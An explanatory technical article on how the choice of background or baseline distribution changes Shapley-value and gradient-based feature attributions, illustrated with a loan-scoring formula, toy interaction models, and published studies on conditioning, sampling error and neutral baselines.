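# Background choice in feature attribution, and predictions that equally accurate models place on opposite sides of the average

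## Feature attributions and the gap they divide up

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes in several features of a case, such as an applicant's income and debts, and outputs a single number, such as a credit score. The attribution gives each feature a signed share of the credit or blame for that number. These methods belong to explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make complicated models intelligible to the people who work with them. The most popular ones use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) call Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution. They tested eight versions on risk data, with professional fraud analysts among the reviewers. The explanations made reviewers more confident in their decisions but did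 not make those decisions more accurate. People evidently rely on these numbers, so it is important to be exact about what they add up to.

### The gap

Take a bank that scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 1.0 × income − 0.9 × debt

where both features count standard deviations from the mean, so that 0 stands for an average income and +1 for an income one standard deviation above it. An obvious attribution would multiply each weight by the applicant's value and stop there. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this product already contains a hidden comparison, with an applicant whose value is zero. In the bank's formula zero happens to mean "average". Elsewhere it can mean almost anything. A model that takes temperature as an input has one zero in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and Sundararajan and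 Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list it among the desirable properties of a method that the attribution come out the same on both scales. The remedy is to state the comparison openly.

Write h for the model, x for the input whose prediction needs explaining, and B for the background, a distribution of reference inputs with which to compare x. (Many papers say "reference distribution" for the same thing.) In practice B is usually the training data or some part of it. The gap is the model's prediction for x minus its average prediction over the background:

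G(h, x) = h(x) − average of h(z), with z drawn from B

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) use the name "gap" in *Partial Order in Chaos*. With every applicant in the background, the bank's average score is 0, because both features average 0. An applicant whose income and debt are both one unit above the mean scores 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the gap is +0.1.

A background can also be a single reference input, called a baseline. Laberge and colleagues used one with models they fitted to COMPAS scores. COMPAS is a commercial program in the United States that rates recently arrested people from 1 to 10 to forecast reoffending. They compared Robert Cannon, 22, whom one of their models scored at 4.9, with James Rivelli, 54, whom it scored at 2.5. Cannon is x, Rivelli is the baseline, and the gap is 2.4 points.

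Now let φ₁, φ₂ and so on up to φ_d be the attributions to the model's d features. The summation rule requires that

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = G(h, x)

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and call this rule "the closest the field has to a universal target". Sundararajan and Najmi regard it as part of how the problem is framed, since the task is to divide the entire difference among the features and the shares must therefore add up to it. The rule is one equation in d unknowns, so it fixes only the total, and the methods differ in how they divide that total among the features.

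### The Shapley value

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, each employee's contribution is the amount the profit rises when she arrives. That amount depends on who is already there (a second cashier adds little to a shop with one customer), so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival.

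For a prediction, the features correspond to the employees and the model's output to the profit.

1. Draw a reference input z from the background. Every feature starts at its value in z, and the prediction starts at h(z).
2. Put the features in some order. Go down the list, and at each feature replace the value from z with the value from x. Record how much the prediction moves, and credit the movement to the feature just switched.
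3. Do the same for every other order, and average each feature's movements.
4. Do all of this for every z in the background, and average once more.

Partway down the list the model is scoring a composite, an input with some values from x and the others from z. In symbols, the attribution to feature i is

φ_i = average, over orders and over z in B, of [h(x's values for i and all features before it, z's values for the rest) − h(x's values for the features before i, z's values for the rest)]

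The summation rule follows from adding up the changes in prediction. For any one order and any one z, the predictions start at h(z) and end at h(x), so the changes from each prediction to the next add up to h(x) − h(z). Averaging over orders doesn't change this total. Averaging over the background replaces h(z) with the average prediction, so the total becomes the gap.

When features interact, their attributions depend on the order in which they are switched from the baseline to their actual values. Sarpong and Commey give the smallest possible case, a model that multiplies two features, with x = (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Switching the first feature leaves the product at 0, and then switching the second raises it to 1, so the second feature is credited with the whole change. In the opposite order, the first feature is credited with all of it. Averaging over the two orders gives each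 feature one half.

The bank's formula has no interactions, so the order in which features are switched doesn't affect their attributions. Suppose the reference applicant has an income of −0.5 and a debt of 0.3, which gives a score of −0.77. Raising income to +1 adds 1.5 to the score, and raising debt to +1 subtracts 0.63, which brings it to 0.1, the score being explained. Averaged over all applicants, the attributions are +1.0 for income and −0.9 for debt. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee (2017) state in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper behind the widely used SHAP software, that a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its background mean. Here that is 1.0 × (1 − 0) for income and −0.9 × (1 − 0) for debt.

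The last averaging step can hide large attributions. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that attributions against a background equal the average of the attributions against each of its members. They then explained a bike-rental model's prediction of 210 rentals in a certain hour. The hour of the day received a mean attribution of only 3 rentals, though it had the largest attribution, in absolute size, in over 60% of the comparisons with single members. Large positive and large negative attributions had cancelled. Sampling also adds noise. With 100 reference inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the same feature ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1.

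Other schemes would also divide up the whole gap, and the usual defence of averaging over orders is a theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. His value is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. The theorem takes the game as given, so anyone applying it to features must still choose a background to define what a feature's "absence" means.

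Even with a fixed background, the attributions depend on how an absent feature is defined. Lundberg and Lee originally defined it by conditioning, which means averaging only over cases that match x on the features already known. Merrick and Taly test this on a toy model that recommends every male applicant for a job as a mover and ignores lifting ability. In their made-up population, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0.9, so the gap is 0.1. The replace operation attributes the whole gap to his sex. Conditioning splits it equally, with 0.05 for his sex and 0.05 for his lifting ability. Lifting ability gets a share even though the model ignores it, because knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man. Laberge and colleagues use the replace operation, as does the loan example.

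Computing either version exactly takes a lot of computation, since the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features in the general case. Beyond that, software samples some of the orders or uses fast exact algorithms that exploit the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

### Gradients along a path

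Integrated Gradients reaches the same total by another route. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line through the space of inputs from a baseline z to x, and add up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − z_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂h/∂x_i (z + t(x − z)) dt

The derivative measures how steeply the prediction changes with feature i at a point on the line, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x. By the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals, the attributions sum to h(x) − h(z). *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced Expected Gradients, which averages these attributions over baselines drawn from the data, so that they sum to G(h, x) for a whole background.

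Path methods need a model with usable gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees. They can also split a gap differently from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire rise of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the line from baseline to input, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature one half. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. In the loan example the slopes are constant, so Expected Gradients returns the same +1.0 and −0.9 as the Shapley value. Laberge and colleagues note that Expected Gradients and the Shapley value agree on every additive model (one that sums separate contributions from each feature) when the whole dataset serves as the background.

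### Why so high, or why so low

Philosophers and psychologists who study explanation have long held that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of that literature, gives the example of Elizabeth opening a door. Someone might ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. These questions are about the same event, but their answers have little in common. The survey calls the alternative the foil and reports that people have one in mind even when they don't state it.

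An attribution that obeys the summation rule is contrastive in this sense, with the background as the foil. The attributions account only for the difference between h(x) and the average prediction over B. Merrick and Taly made this connection explicitly and concluded that whoever wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest, the natural comparison is with essays that got an A−, since the student presumably wants to know what kept the essay from the next grade up.

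Laberge and colleagues use attributions to explain why h(x) is so high, or so low, compared with the average prediction on B. The sign of the gap determines which of these needs explaining, and they insist on establishing it before computing any attributions. The bank's applicant has a gap of +0.1, so the question is why she scores above average. The answer is her income, with an attribution of +1.0, while her debt lowered the score. If the gap were negative, the question would be why she scores below average, and the answer would be her debt, with her income partly offsetting it. A reader who mistakes the sign can therefore take the wrong feature for the reason even when every attribution is correct.

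Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose own prediction is close to zero, such as an all-black picture for a network that recognises objects. The gap is then almost equal to the prediction, so one can read the attributions as shares of the output without considering the baseline. Their networks produce scores between 0 and 1, so the gap can hardly fall below zero and its sign can be ignored. When the baseline is an average over a population, the gap can be positive or negative. Unless the model gives everyone the same score, some members of the background lie above the average and others below it, and a few may lie so close that it is hard to be sure which side they are on.

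The applicant is one of these. Her gap of +0.1 is what remains after +1.0 and −0.9 nearly cancel, so a modest change in either weight would make it negative. The gap also depends on the bank's choice of B, which could have been something other than all past applicants, and on its choice of model. Other models may fit the bank's records equally well (statisticians call the collection of such models the Rashomon set), and one of them may put the same applicant below the average.

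## How the background changes an attribution

Suppose the bank keeps its formula but compares the applicant only with people whose loans it approved, who have an average income of +0.5 and an average debt of −0.2. Their average score is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. The applicant still scores 0.1, so her gap from the average falls from +0.1 to −0.58. The attribution to income drops from +1.0 to 1.0 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.5, and the attribution to debt goes from −0.9 to −0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = −1.08. Although the model and the applicant are the same, the bank now has to explain why she scores below average instead of above it, and the reason is her debt instead of her income.

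### Averaging over reference inputs

Write φ_i(h, x, B) for the attribution to feature i against a background B, and φ_i(h, x, z) for the attribution against a single baseline z. The identity that Merrick and Taly proved is

φ_i(h, x, B) = average of φ_i(h, x, z), with z drawn from B

This is the last step in calculating Shapley values. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) derives the same identity from the regression that the SHAP software solves to estimate Shapley values. Fitting the regression to all the reference inputs at once gives the mean of the solutions for each input.

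Mixing two backgrounds averages their attributions in proportion to the mix. If half the reference inputs come from all applicants and half from approved ones, the attribution to income is +0.75, halfway between +1.0 and +0.5, and the attribution to debt is −0.99. They sum to −0.24, which is also halfway between the gaps for the two backgrounds.

The identity also limits how much a new background can change an attribution, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If a feature's attribution is positive against every one of the bank's records, reweighting the records can't make the average negative. If it is positive against some and negative against others, reweighting can give the average either sign. In Merrick and Taly's bike-rental model, the hour of the day had attributions of both signs, so a background weighted towards busy or quiet hours would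 have upset the balance between them.

### What happens to the gap

If B′ replaces B, then h(x) cancels out of the change in the gap:

G under B′ − G under B = average prediction over B − average prediction over B′

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so every input's gap changes by the same amount. When the bank switches the background to approved applicants, everyone's gap falls by 0.68 and their ranking by gap stays the same. The gap changes sign for exactly the applicants who score between the two averages, here 0 and 0.68. An applicant who scores 2 is above both averages.

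When the background changes, each attribution in an additive model shifts by its own constant, because the attribution to a feature is that feature's contribution at x minus its average contribution over the background. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, give an example with a model that adds up four features. The input is (1, 2, 3, 4), so the prediction is 10. Against a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 reference inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The gap between the prediction and the background average changes from +10 to about −10, all four attributions change sign, and the feature that had the largest attribution now has the smallest in absolute size.

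Geada and colleagues accept that both sets of numbers are correct, but they think the second set poorly reflects how the model works. That is a fair complaint if the reader wants to recover the terms of the sum. But the negative numbers are the right ones for explaining why the prediction is 10 when the population averages about 20, because every feature is below its average of 5 and the first is furthest below. Geada and colleagues also concede that the zero baseline works so well here only because they already knew what the model does.

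What a baseline of zeros represents can even change without anyone noticing. Chen and colleagues consider a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender, and explain its prediction for a man. If men are coded as 0, the attribution to gender is 0. If men are coded as 1, and the coefficients are adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, the attribution is −10. The attribution changes because the all-zeros baseline represents a man under the first coding and a woman under the second. With a baseline of feature averages, the attribution is the same under both codings.

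### Equal gaps with different attributions

Two backgrounds with the same average prediction give the same gap but can give different explanations, even for the bank's formula. A reference applicant with average income and debt scores 0, and so does one with an income of 1.8 and a debt of 2.0. Against the first, the attributions are +1.0 for income and −0.9 for debt; against the second, they are −0.8 and +0.9. The gap is +0.1 in both cases, but both attributions change sign.

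This reversal at least has a simple cause: the applicant earns more than one reference person and less than the other. In an additive model, the attribution to a feature depends only on the reference values of that same feature. Interactions take this away. Consider again the model that multiplies two features, h = x₁ × x₂, at x = (1, 1). With a baseline (z₁, z₂), averaging over the two orders gives

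φ₁ = ½ (x₁ − z₁)(x₂ + z₂)

φ₂ = ½ (x₂ − z₂)(x₁ + z₁)

Three baselines for which the model predicts 0 give these results:

| Baseline | Gap | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, −3) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The first feature and the prediction both go from 0 to 1 in every row, yet the first feature's attribution can be positive or negative. In the last row, switching the first feature changes the product from 0 to −3 if the second feature is still at −3, and from 0 to 1 if the second feature has already switched to 1. The attribution is the average of these two changes, −3 and +1, which is −1.

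More generally, a baseline of (0, b) always leaves a gap of 1 and gives attributions of (1 + b)/2 and (1 − b)/2. Varying b can produce any two attributions that sum to 1, so the gap does not determine the attributions, or even their signs. How much this matters for a particular model depends on which baseline values are realistic. If both features must lie between 0 and 1, so must b, and the first attribution stays between 0.5 and 1. It becomes negative only when b is below −1.

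For the product model with a whole background, the two attributions sum to x₁x₂ minus the average of z₁z₂, and their difference, φ₁ − φ₂, is x₁ times the average of z₂ minus x₂ times the average of z₁. Two whole backgrounds can therefore also have the same average product but split that sum differently, because their feature averages differ.

Herren and colleagues tabulated Shapley values for four small models at the input (1, 1, 1), under four different backgrounds. One model is −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, which predicts 0 for this input. When the reference features are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attributions are −2, 1.5 and 0.5. When the reference inputs cluster tightly around (1, 1, 1), the attributions are all 0. The gap between the prediction and the background's average prediction is 0 in both cases, but a reader of the first explanation would conclude that large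 effects cancel out, and a reader of the second that there is nothing to explain.

Another of their models includes 1.5 times the absolute value of x₂. The attribution to x₂ is 1.50 against a single baseline of zeros but only 0.31 against the independent population, even though x₂ also averages zero there. The absolute value of x₂ is positive on both sides of zero, so it averages about 0.8 across the population. When a model isn't linear, a reference person at the mean of every feature can be a poor substitute for the population.

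### Replacing absent features or conditioning on known ones

All these calculations use the replace operation. The alternative, conditioning, averages only over reference inputs that match x on the known features. The choice between replacing and conditioning is separate from the choice of background, though the two choices affect each other.

Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, so it predicts 1 for the input x = (1, 1). We can explain this prediction using two different backgrounds. In the first, half the reference inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the features always match. In the second, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, so the features are independent. The average prediction is 0.5 in both, so the gap between the model's prediction for x and the average is also 0.5 in both.

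| Background | Attributions with replacement | Attributions with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Features always match | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Features independent | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

When the features always match, learning that x₂ = 1 leaves only the reference input (1, 1), for which the model predicts 1. The first feature in the order therefore receives the whole gap, and averaging over the two orders splits it equally. When the features are independent, x₂ gives no information about x₁, and the ignored feature gets nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that the two treatments coincide whenever the background's features are independent. They also proved that, for any input and any single baseline, there is a distribution for which conditioning gives attributions arbitrarily close to those against that baseline, so one can restate a disagreement about treatments as one about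 distributions.

Conditioning also breaks the averaging identity. Replacement gives x₂ an attribution of 0 against (0, 0) alone and against (1, 1) alone, so the average is 0, but conditioning gives 0.25. An attribution is therefore guaranteed to stay within the range of the individual comparisons only under replacement.

Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on the records of 442 diabetes patients. They fitted a linear model to predict the progress of the disease from ten features, and the fitting method gave seven of them a weight of zero. Conditioning still assigned non-zero attributions to those seven. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor trying to confirm that a model doesn't use a protected feature could see an attribution for it and wrongly conclude that the model does use it. Chen and colleagues point out that conditioning can also reveal when a model relies on a protected characteristic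 through other features that correlate with it. In a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input, conditioning gave the index high importance because inputs such as arm circumference and blood pressure carry much of the same information.

So the disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. Replacement describes how the model's output responds to its inputs, while conditioning describes which facts about a person are informative about that output. Replacement gives the model combinations that may not exist, such as one person's weight with another's body mass index, and its output for them may not be sensible. Conditioning needs reference inputs that match x, and with continuous features there may be none. Chen and colleagues mention a height of 5.879 feet, which few people in a dataset will share exactly.

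If no other data point matches x on any feature, conditioning on any single feature leaves only x itself. The first feature in each order then receives the whole gap, and after averaging, all features get equal attributions, whatever the model computes. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide that.

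The effect of the background can be separated from the effect of conditioning with another model from Herren and colleagues. This model, −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2x₂x₃, adds an interaction to their linear model and predicts −2 at (1, 1, 1). They compare the independent background with one whose features have the same means and standard deviations but correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, and they use conditioning for the correlated one. The middle row below is not in their table but follows from the definition of replacement.

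| Background and treatment | Gap | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, either treatment | −2.0 | −2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Correlated, replacement | −0.5 | −2.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlated, conditioning | −0.5 | −0.47 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The top and middle rows differ only in the background. The correlation raises the average of x₂x₃ from 0 to 0.75, which lowers the average prediction from 0 to −1.5 and shrinks the gap. The third feature's attribution also changes sign. The middle and bottom rows differ only in the treatment. The gap stays at −0.5, but the first attribution loses most of its size and the other two shrink almost to zero. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would not reveal that the background raised the second attribution before conditioning removed it.

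Some methods draw each absent feature separately, which removes even the correlations among the replacement values. This amounts to another change of background. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with the product model and the background in which the two features always match. Drawing the features separately lowers the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.25, so the gap between the prediction at (1, 1) and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

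### Comparisons on real data

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues audited most of these options. Their eight versions include baselines of zeros and of feature averages, uniform draws, both kinds of replacement, conditioning, and two that select reference inputs by the model's prediction for them. They applied each version to two types of model on five datasets. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases on identical screens.

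The baselines of zeros and of feature averages differ only in the reference input. With zeros, the odds that a reviewer rated an explanation as clear were 0.57 times the study's average. With feature averages, they were 1.17 times the average, a difference that could be due to chance. Drawing every absent feature separately did best, at 1.52 times the average. The two kinds of replacement ranked features very similarly, but the ranking from the baseline of zeros did not match those from the versions that draw on real data.

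Confidence followed a different pattern. Compared with no explanation, conditioning multiplied the odds of higher confidence by 1.58 and the baseline of averages multiplied them by 1.49, while ordinary replacement had no reliable effect. None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, so the study gives no reason to think that the version rated clearest is also the most useful.

The researchers trained neural networks to output the attributions, both to produce explanations quickly and to treat all versions alike. With the baseline of zeros, the network's top feature matched that of a slower, more careful computation 90% of the time, compared with only 63% for conditioning and 53% for the version that searches for reference inputs with a target prediction. The researchers attribute the differences between versions to the definitions themselves, but for the last two, some of the difference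 may come from the approximation.

Geada and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with a model that predicts house prices in California. They used four kinds of background: the full training set of 16,512 housing blocks, random samples from it, 100 cluster centres that summarise it, and artificial inputs whose predicted price is close to the lowest in the data. The first three gave very similar attributions. With the artificial inputs, almost every attribution was positive, as one would expect when the comparison is with the cheapest housing.

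The similarity of the first three fits a remark in *RelShap* (2026), which introduces a variant of Shapley explanations. *RelShap* says that drawing the background from the training data rather than the full dataset makes a negligible difference if the two have the same distribution. The paper gives this as a reason to leave the choice open and does not test it, but the averaging identity supports it, since averages over two large samples from one population will be close. The paper also warns that a heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated background can distort explanations substantially. The important choice is which population to compare with, and people have proposed several rules for making it.

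### The error from a small sample

Even after choosing a population, people rarely use all of it, because the software has to run the model for every combination of reference input and feature subset it considers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, needed about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions with 100 reference inputs and 1,024 subsets. The official SHAP tutorials also commonly use a sample of 100.

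When reference inputs are drawn from the background with replacement, the averaging identity makes estimating the attribution an ordinary sampling problem. Chen and colleagues note that attributions from a random sample are unbiased estimates of those from the full background. The typical error is the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions divided by √n, where n is the number of reference inputs drawn. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule of thumb of 100 points for a 10% relative error and 10,000 for 1%.

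For the sum of four features, the published attributions differ from the exact values of −4, −3, −2 and −1 by between 0.07 and 0.34. Errors of this size are expected with 100 draws. Values drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the average of 100 draws has a typical error of about 0.29.

Hwang and colleagues measured how such errors affect the ranking of features, which is what most readers look at. They kept the trained model fixed, drew five backgrounds of 100 rows each, and compared the resulting explanations of each prediction in pairs. With a neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the two explanations in a pair had different top features 42.9% of the time. On two much smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the usual top feature kept its place in 96 to 97% of runs. Even on Give Me Some Credit, the attributions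 changed little in absolute terms, but a small error is enough to reorder features with nearly equal attributions. This reordering also occurred among confident predictions.

Hwang and colleagues caution that their design doesn't fully separate the background sample from other sources of randomness, such as the choice of feature subsets. This probably matters less for the 42.9% than for their other results, because Give Me Some Credit has ten features and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, exactly the number their budget allowed.

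*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds gave more stable attributions and rankings, and recommends using as much data as is practical, up to the entire training set. It tested only one dataset and one model, but sampling theory predicts the same result.

A better-chosen sample of the same size also helps. Baniecki and colleagues select reference rows with kernel thinning, an algorithm that looks for a small subset distributed much like the full data. On five datasets, it reduced the error in Shapley attributions by roughly 20 to 45% compared with random samples, and selection took seconds at most. They estimate that random sampling needs two to three times as many rows to do as well. When Hwang and colleagues tried the method on Give Me Some Credit, the top feature still differed in 32.0% of pairs, down from 42.9%.

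Clustering is more problematic. Chen and colleagues suggest it for small backgrounds because cluster centres cover the data more evenly than a few random rows. Hwang and colleagues confirmed that it makes repeated runs agree much better, but on Give Me Some Credit, attributions from cluster centres were roughly three to eight times further from the full-background result than attributions from random samples. Cluster centres form a different background, with its own average prediction and attributions, so repeating the calculation doesn't bring the result closer to the full-background one. This doesn't really contradict the California result, because Geada and colleagues compared the sizes of attributions, and the distances that Hwang and colleagues found were also small in absolute terms. The harm was again in the rankings.

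The gap has a sampling error too. If income and debt are uncorrelated among the bank's applicants, scores have a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.9²), or about 1.35, so the average score of 100 applicants has a typical error of 0.13, which is larger than the applicant's gap of 0.1. In about 23% of such samples, she would fall below the average, and the attributions would add up to a negative gap. An average prediction takes only one run of the model per record, so the bank can compute the gap from all its records, even if it uses only 100 for the attributions, and check that the two gaps have the same sign.

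## Rules proposed for choosing a background

Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.38. The applicant scores 0.1, slightly above the average of 0 for all applicants, so the bank refuses her. She might want to know why her score differs from the average, why it is below 0.38, or why the bank refused her but lent to people much like her. Each question needs a different background, and researchers have proposed rules for building each one.

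The rules also differ in whether the reference inputs depend on the model. The bank can list the members of a fixed background, such as all past applicants, without running the model. For a model-dependent background, such as everyone the model would accept, it needs the model's predictions. A bank with a single model can mostly ignore this distinction, but if it compares several models, a model-dependent rule produces a separate reference group for each. Two attributions may then differ because the models score the applicant differently, or only because the reference groups differ.

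### The whole training sample

The usual background is the training data, which is fixed and suits the question of why a prediction differs from the model's predictions for people in general. Nobody has to decide which cases are relevant, and every reference input is a real one, weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

Artificial reference inputs can produce very misleading attributions. Merrick and Taly studied a model that estimates the probability that an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained its prediction for a person with no capital gains. With references drawn uniformly from the range of possible values, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, almost the entire gap between the person's prediction and the average prediction for the references. Over 90% of the people in the data also had no capital gains, but a uniform draw almost never produces exactly zero,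 so nearly all the references had gains that most people lack. With references drawn from the real data, the attribution was −0.03.

A single reference can also create a different kind of blind spot. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained an image classifier against an all-black baseline. Black pixels received little attribution even where they visibly mattered, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. Dark pixels received much more attribution when the background was 1,000 random training images.

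The main objection to using the whole sample is that it includes many comparisons nobody would ask about. Merrick and Taly chose a well-educated person whose prediction was surprisingly low, about 0.06. Against the whole dataset, education had an attribution of only −0.01. They then computed the attributions against each reference separately and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the references into five groups with similar attributions. Of the references, 55% had similarly low predictions, and every attribution against them was close to zero. Another 2% had high predictions, averaging 0.67, and the attribution of education against them was −0.47. Against a further 28%, it was +0.08.

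This grouping also addresses the objection, because it keeps the whole sample and reports the different comparisons inside it. But the explanation is longer, with five lists of numbers instead of one. The references remain fixed, but the groups depend on the model, because the algorithm forms them from the model's attributions.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives a made-up example of a refused applicant with two features. One feature counts in the applicant's favour when the background is the training set, but contributes most to the refusal when the background is similar applicants who were successful. Albini and colleagues accept that the training-set comparison may help developers, who know what typical values look like. Applicants usually don't know this, so they learn little from hearing that their value is better than typical.

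### A chosen comparison group

Merrick and Taly advise choosing the references deliberately, and they propose a three-step procedure based on this advice. The user first formulates a contrastive question to select the relevant references, then approximates the attributions against each of them, and finally summarises the results with a measure of their spread.

They applied it to a model that predicts whether borrowers from Lending Club, an online lender, will default. They assumed that the lender accepts the 15% of applications with the lowest predicted risk, and looked at a high-income borrower with a predicted risk of 0.28, whom it would refuse. With all applications as the background, the number of recently opened accounts had an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio had 0.00. With only accepted applications as the background, recently opened accounts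 had 0.11, and the other three had 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts are the main reason in both cases, but a borrower who saw only the first list would conclude that her credit score and debts had played no part.

This background depends on the model, since "accepted" here means accepted by the model. If a bank instead used its records of past approvals, the background would not change with the model, even though that group is also called "accepted".

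Chen, Lundberg and Lee build comparison groups from the features alone. They explained a neural network that predicts death within fifteen years from a large US health survey. For a man of 74, comparison with the general population gave large attributions to age and sex, because that population includes many younger people and many women. When they compared him with older men only, sex received no attribution, age received less, and physical activity received much more, because older men are less active than the general population and his own activity stood out. To avoid picking such groups by hand, they ran k-means on age and sex, which produced eight groups. They recommend clustering on meaningful features that people can't change. The background then depends on the person's age and sex, but not on the model.

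To test this, they removed features in order of their attributions, replacing each with the average for older men, and recorded how quickly the predictions changed. Attributions against older men predicted these changes much better than attributions against the general population. They present this as evidence that the method answers the question about older men, and it is good evidence of that. It can't show that this question is better than the one about the general population, because the replacement values came from the same group as the background.

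Matching also hides the effects of the features used to match. If the bank compared women only with women, sex would receive an attribution of zero however heavily the model weighted it, because replacing a woman's sex with a value from the background would never change it. This is harmless for the man of 74, who can't change his age or sex and already knows that both affect his risk. But someone checking a lender for discrimination needs a background in which sex varies.

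A broader worry is that whoever chooses the background group can choose the reasons given for a prediction. Disclosing the group helps, but no experiment can establish which group is right. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that it is unclear how to formally evaluate a method when people are owed explanations for their own sake, rather than as a means to better performance on some task. The remaining rules are meant to limit the freedom to choose a group by tying the background to the model's output.

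### A neutral baseline on the decision boundary

When a decision depends only on whether a prediction falls above or below a threshold, the threshold is a natural point of comparison. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) calls this threshold the neutrality value and proposes finding a single reference input whose prediction equals it. The attributions then add up to the difference between the prediction and the threshold, which is what someone who has just missed the threshold wants to understand.

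Many inputs lie on the threshold, so the rule needs a way to select one. For a model that takes a weighted sum of its features, and perhaps passes the result through an increasing function, the procedure is:

1. Pick a percentile p. Set each feature with a positive weight to its pth percentile in the data, and each feature with a negative weight to its (100 − p)th percentile.
2. Start at p = 0, which gives the lowest prediction of any such input, and raise p in small steps.
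3. Stop when the prediction is close enough to the threshold.

A suitable p always exists if the threshold is within the model's range and the features vary continuously. The prediction then moves without jumps from its lowest to its highest value, so it must cross the threshold. Izzo and colleagues call the candidates "fair" because every feature is at an equally favourable point of its own distribution.

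If income and debt in the bank example follow a normal distribution, an income of 0.2 is at the 58th percentile and a debt of −0.2 is at the 42nd. Together they score 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38, the pass mark. Against this baseline, the applicant's attributions are 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.8 for income and −0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = −1.08 for debt. They sum to −0.28, the amount by which she missed the pass mark.

In a network with several layers, increasing a feature can raise the output in one region and lower it in another, so there is no simple ordering by p. Izzo and colleagues treat each node as a small weighted-sum model and work backwards from the output, finding the neutral value for each node in turn. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

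Izzo and colleagues tested the neutral baseline on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card defaults. In one test, they replaced features with their baseline values, most important first, and measured how far the output remained from 0.5, where the model is undecided. Only the neutral baseline brought the output steadily to 0.5 on both kinds of data. With this baseline the test must end at 0.5, because the baseline is defined as an input whose prediction is 0.5. In another test, they replaced the most important features with averages, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. The whole-data background did best on the synthetic data, and the neutral baseline did best on a sample of only about 300 credit card records. They concluded that the two rank features about equally well, so the reason to choose the neutral baseline is its meaning, not better rankings.

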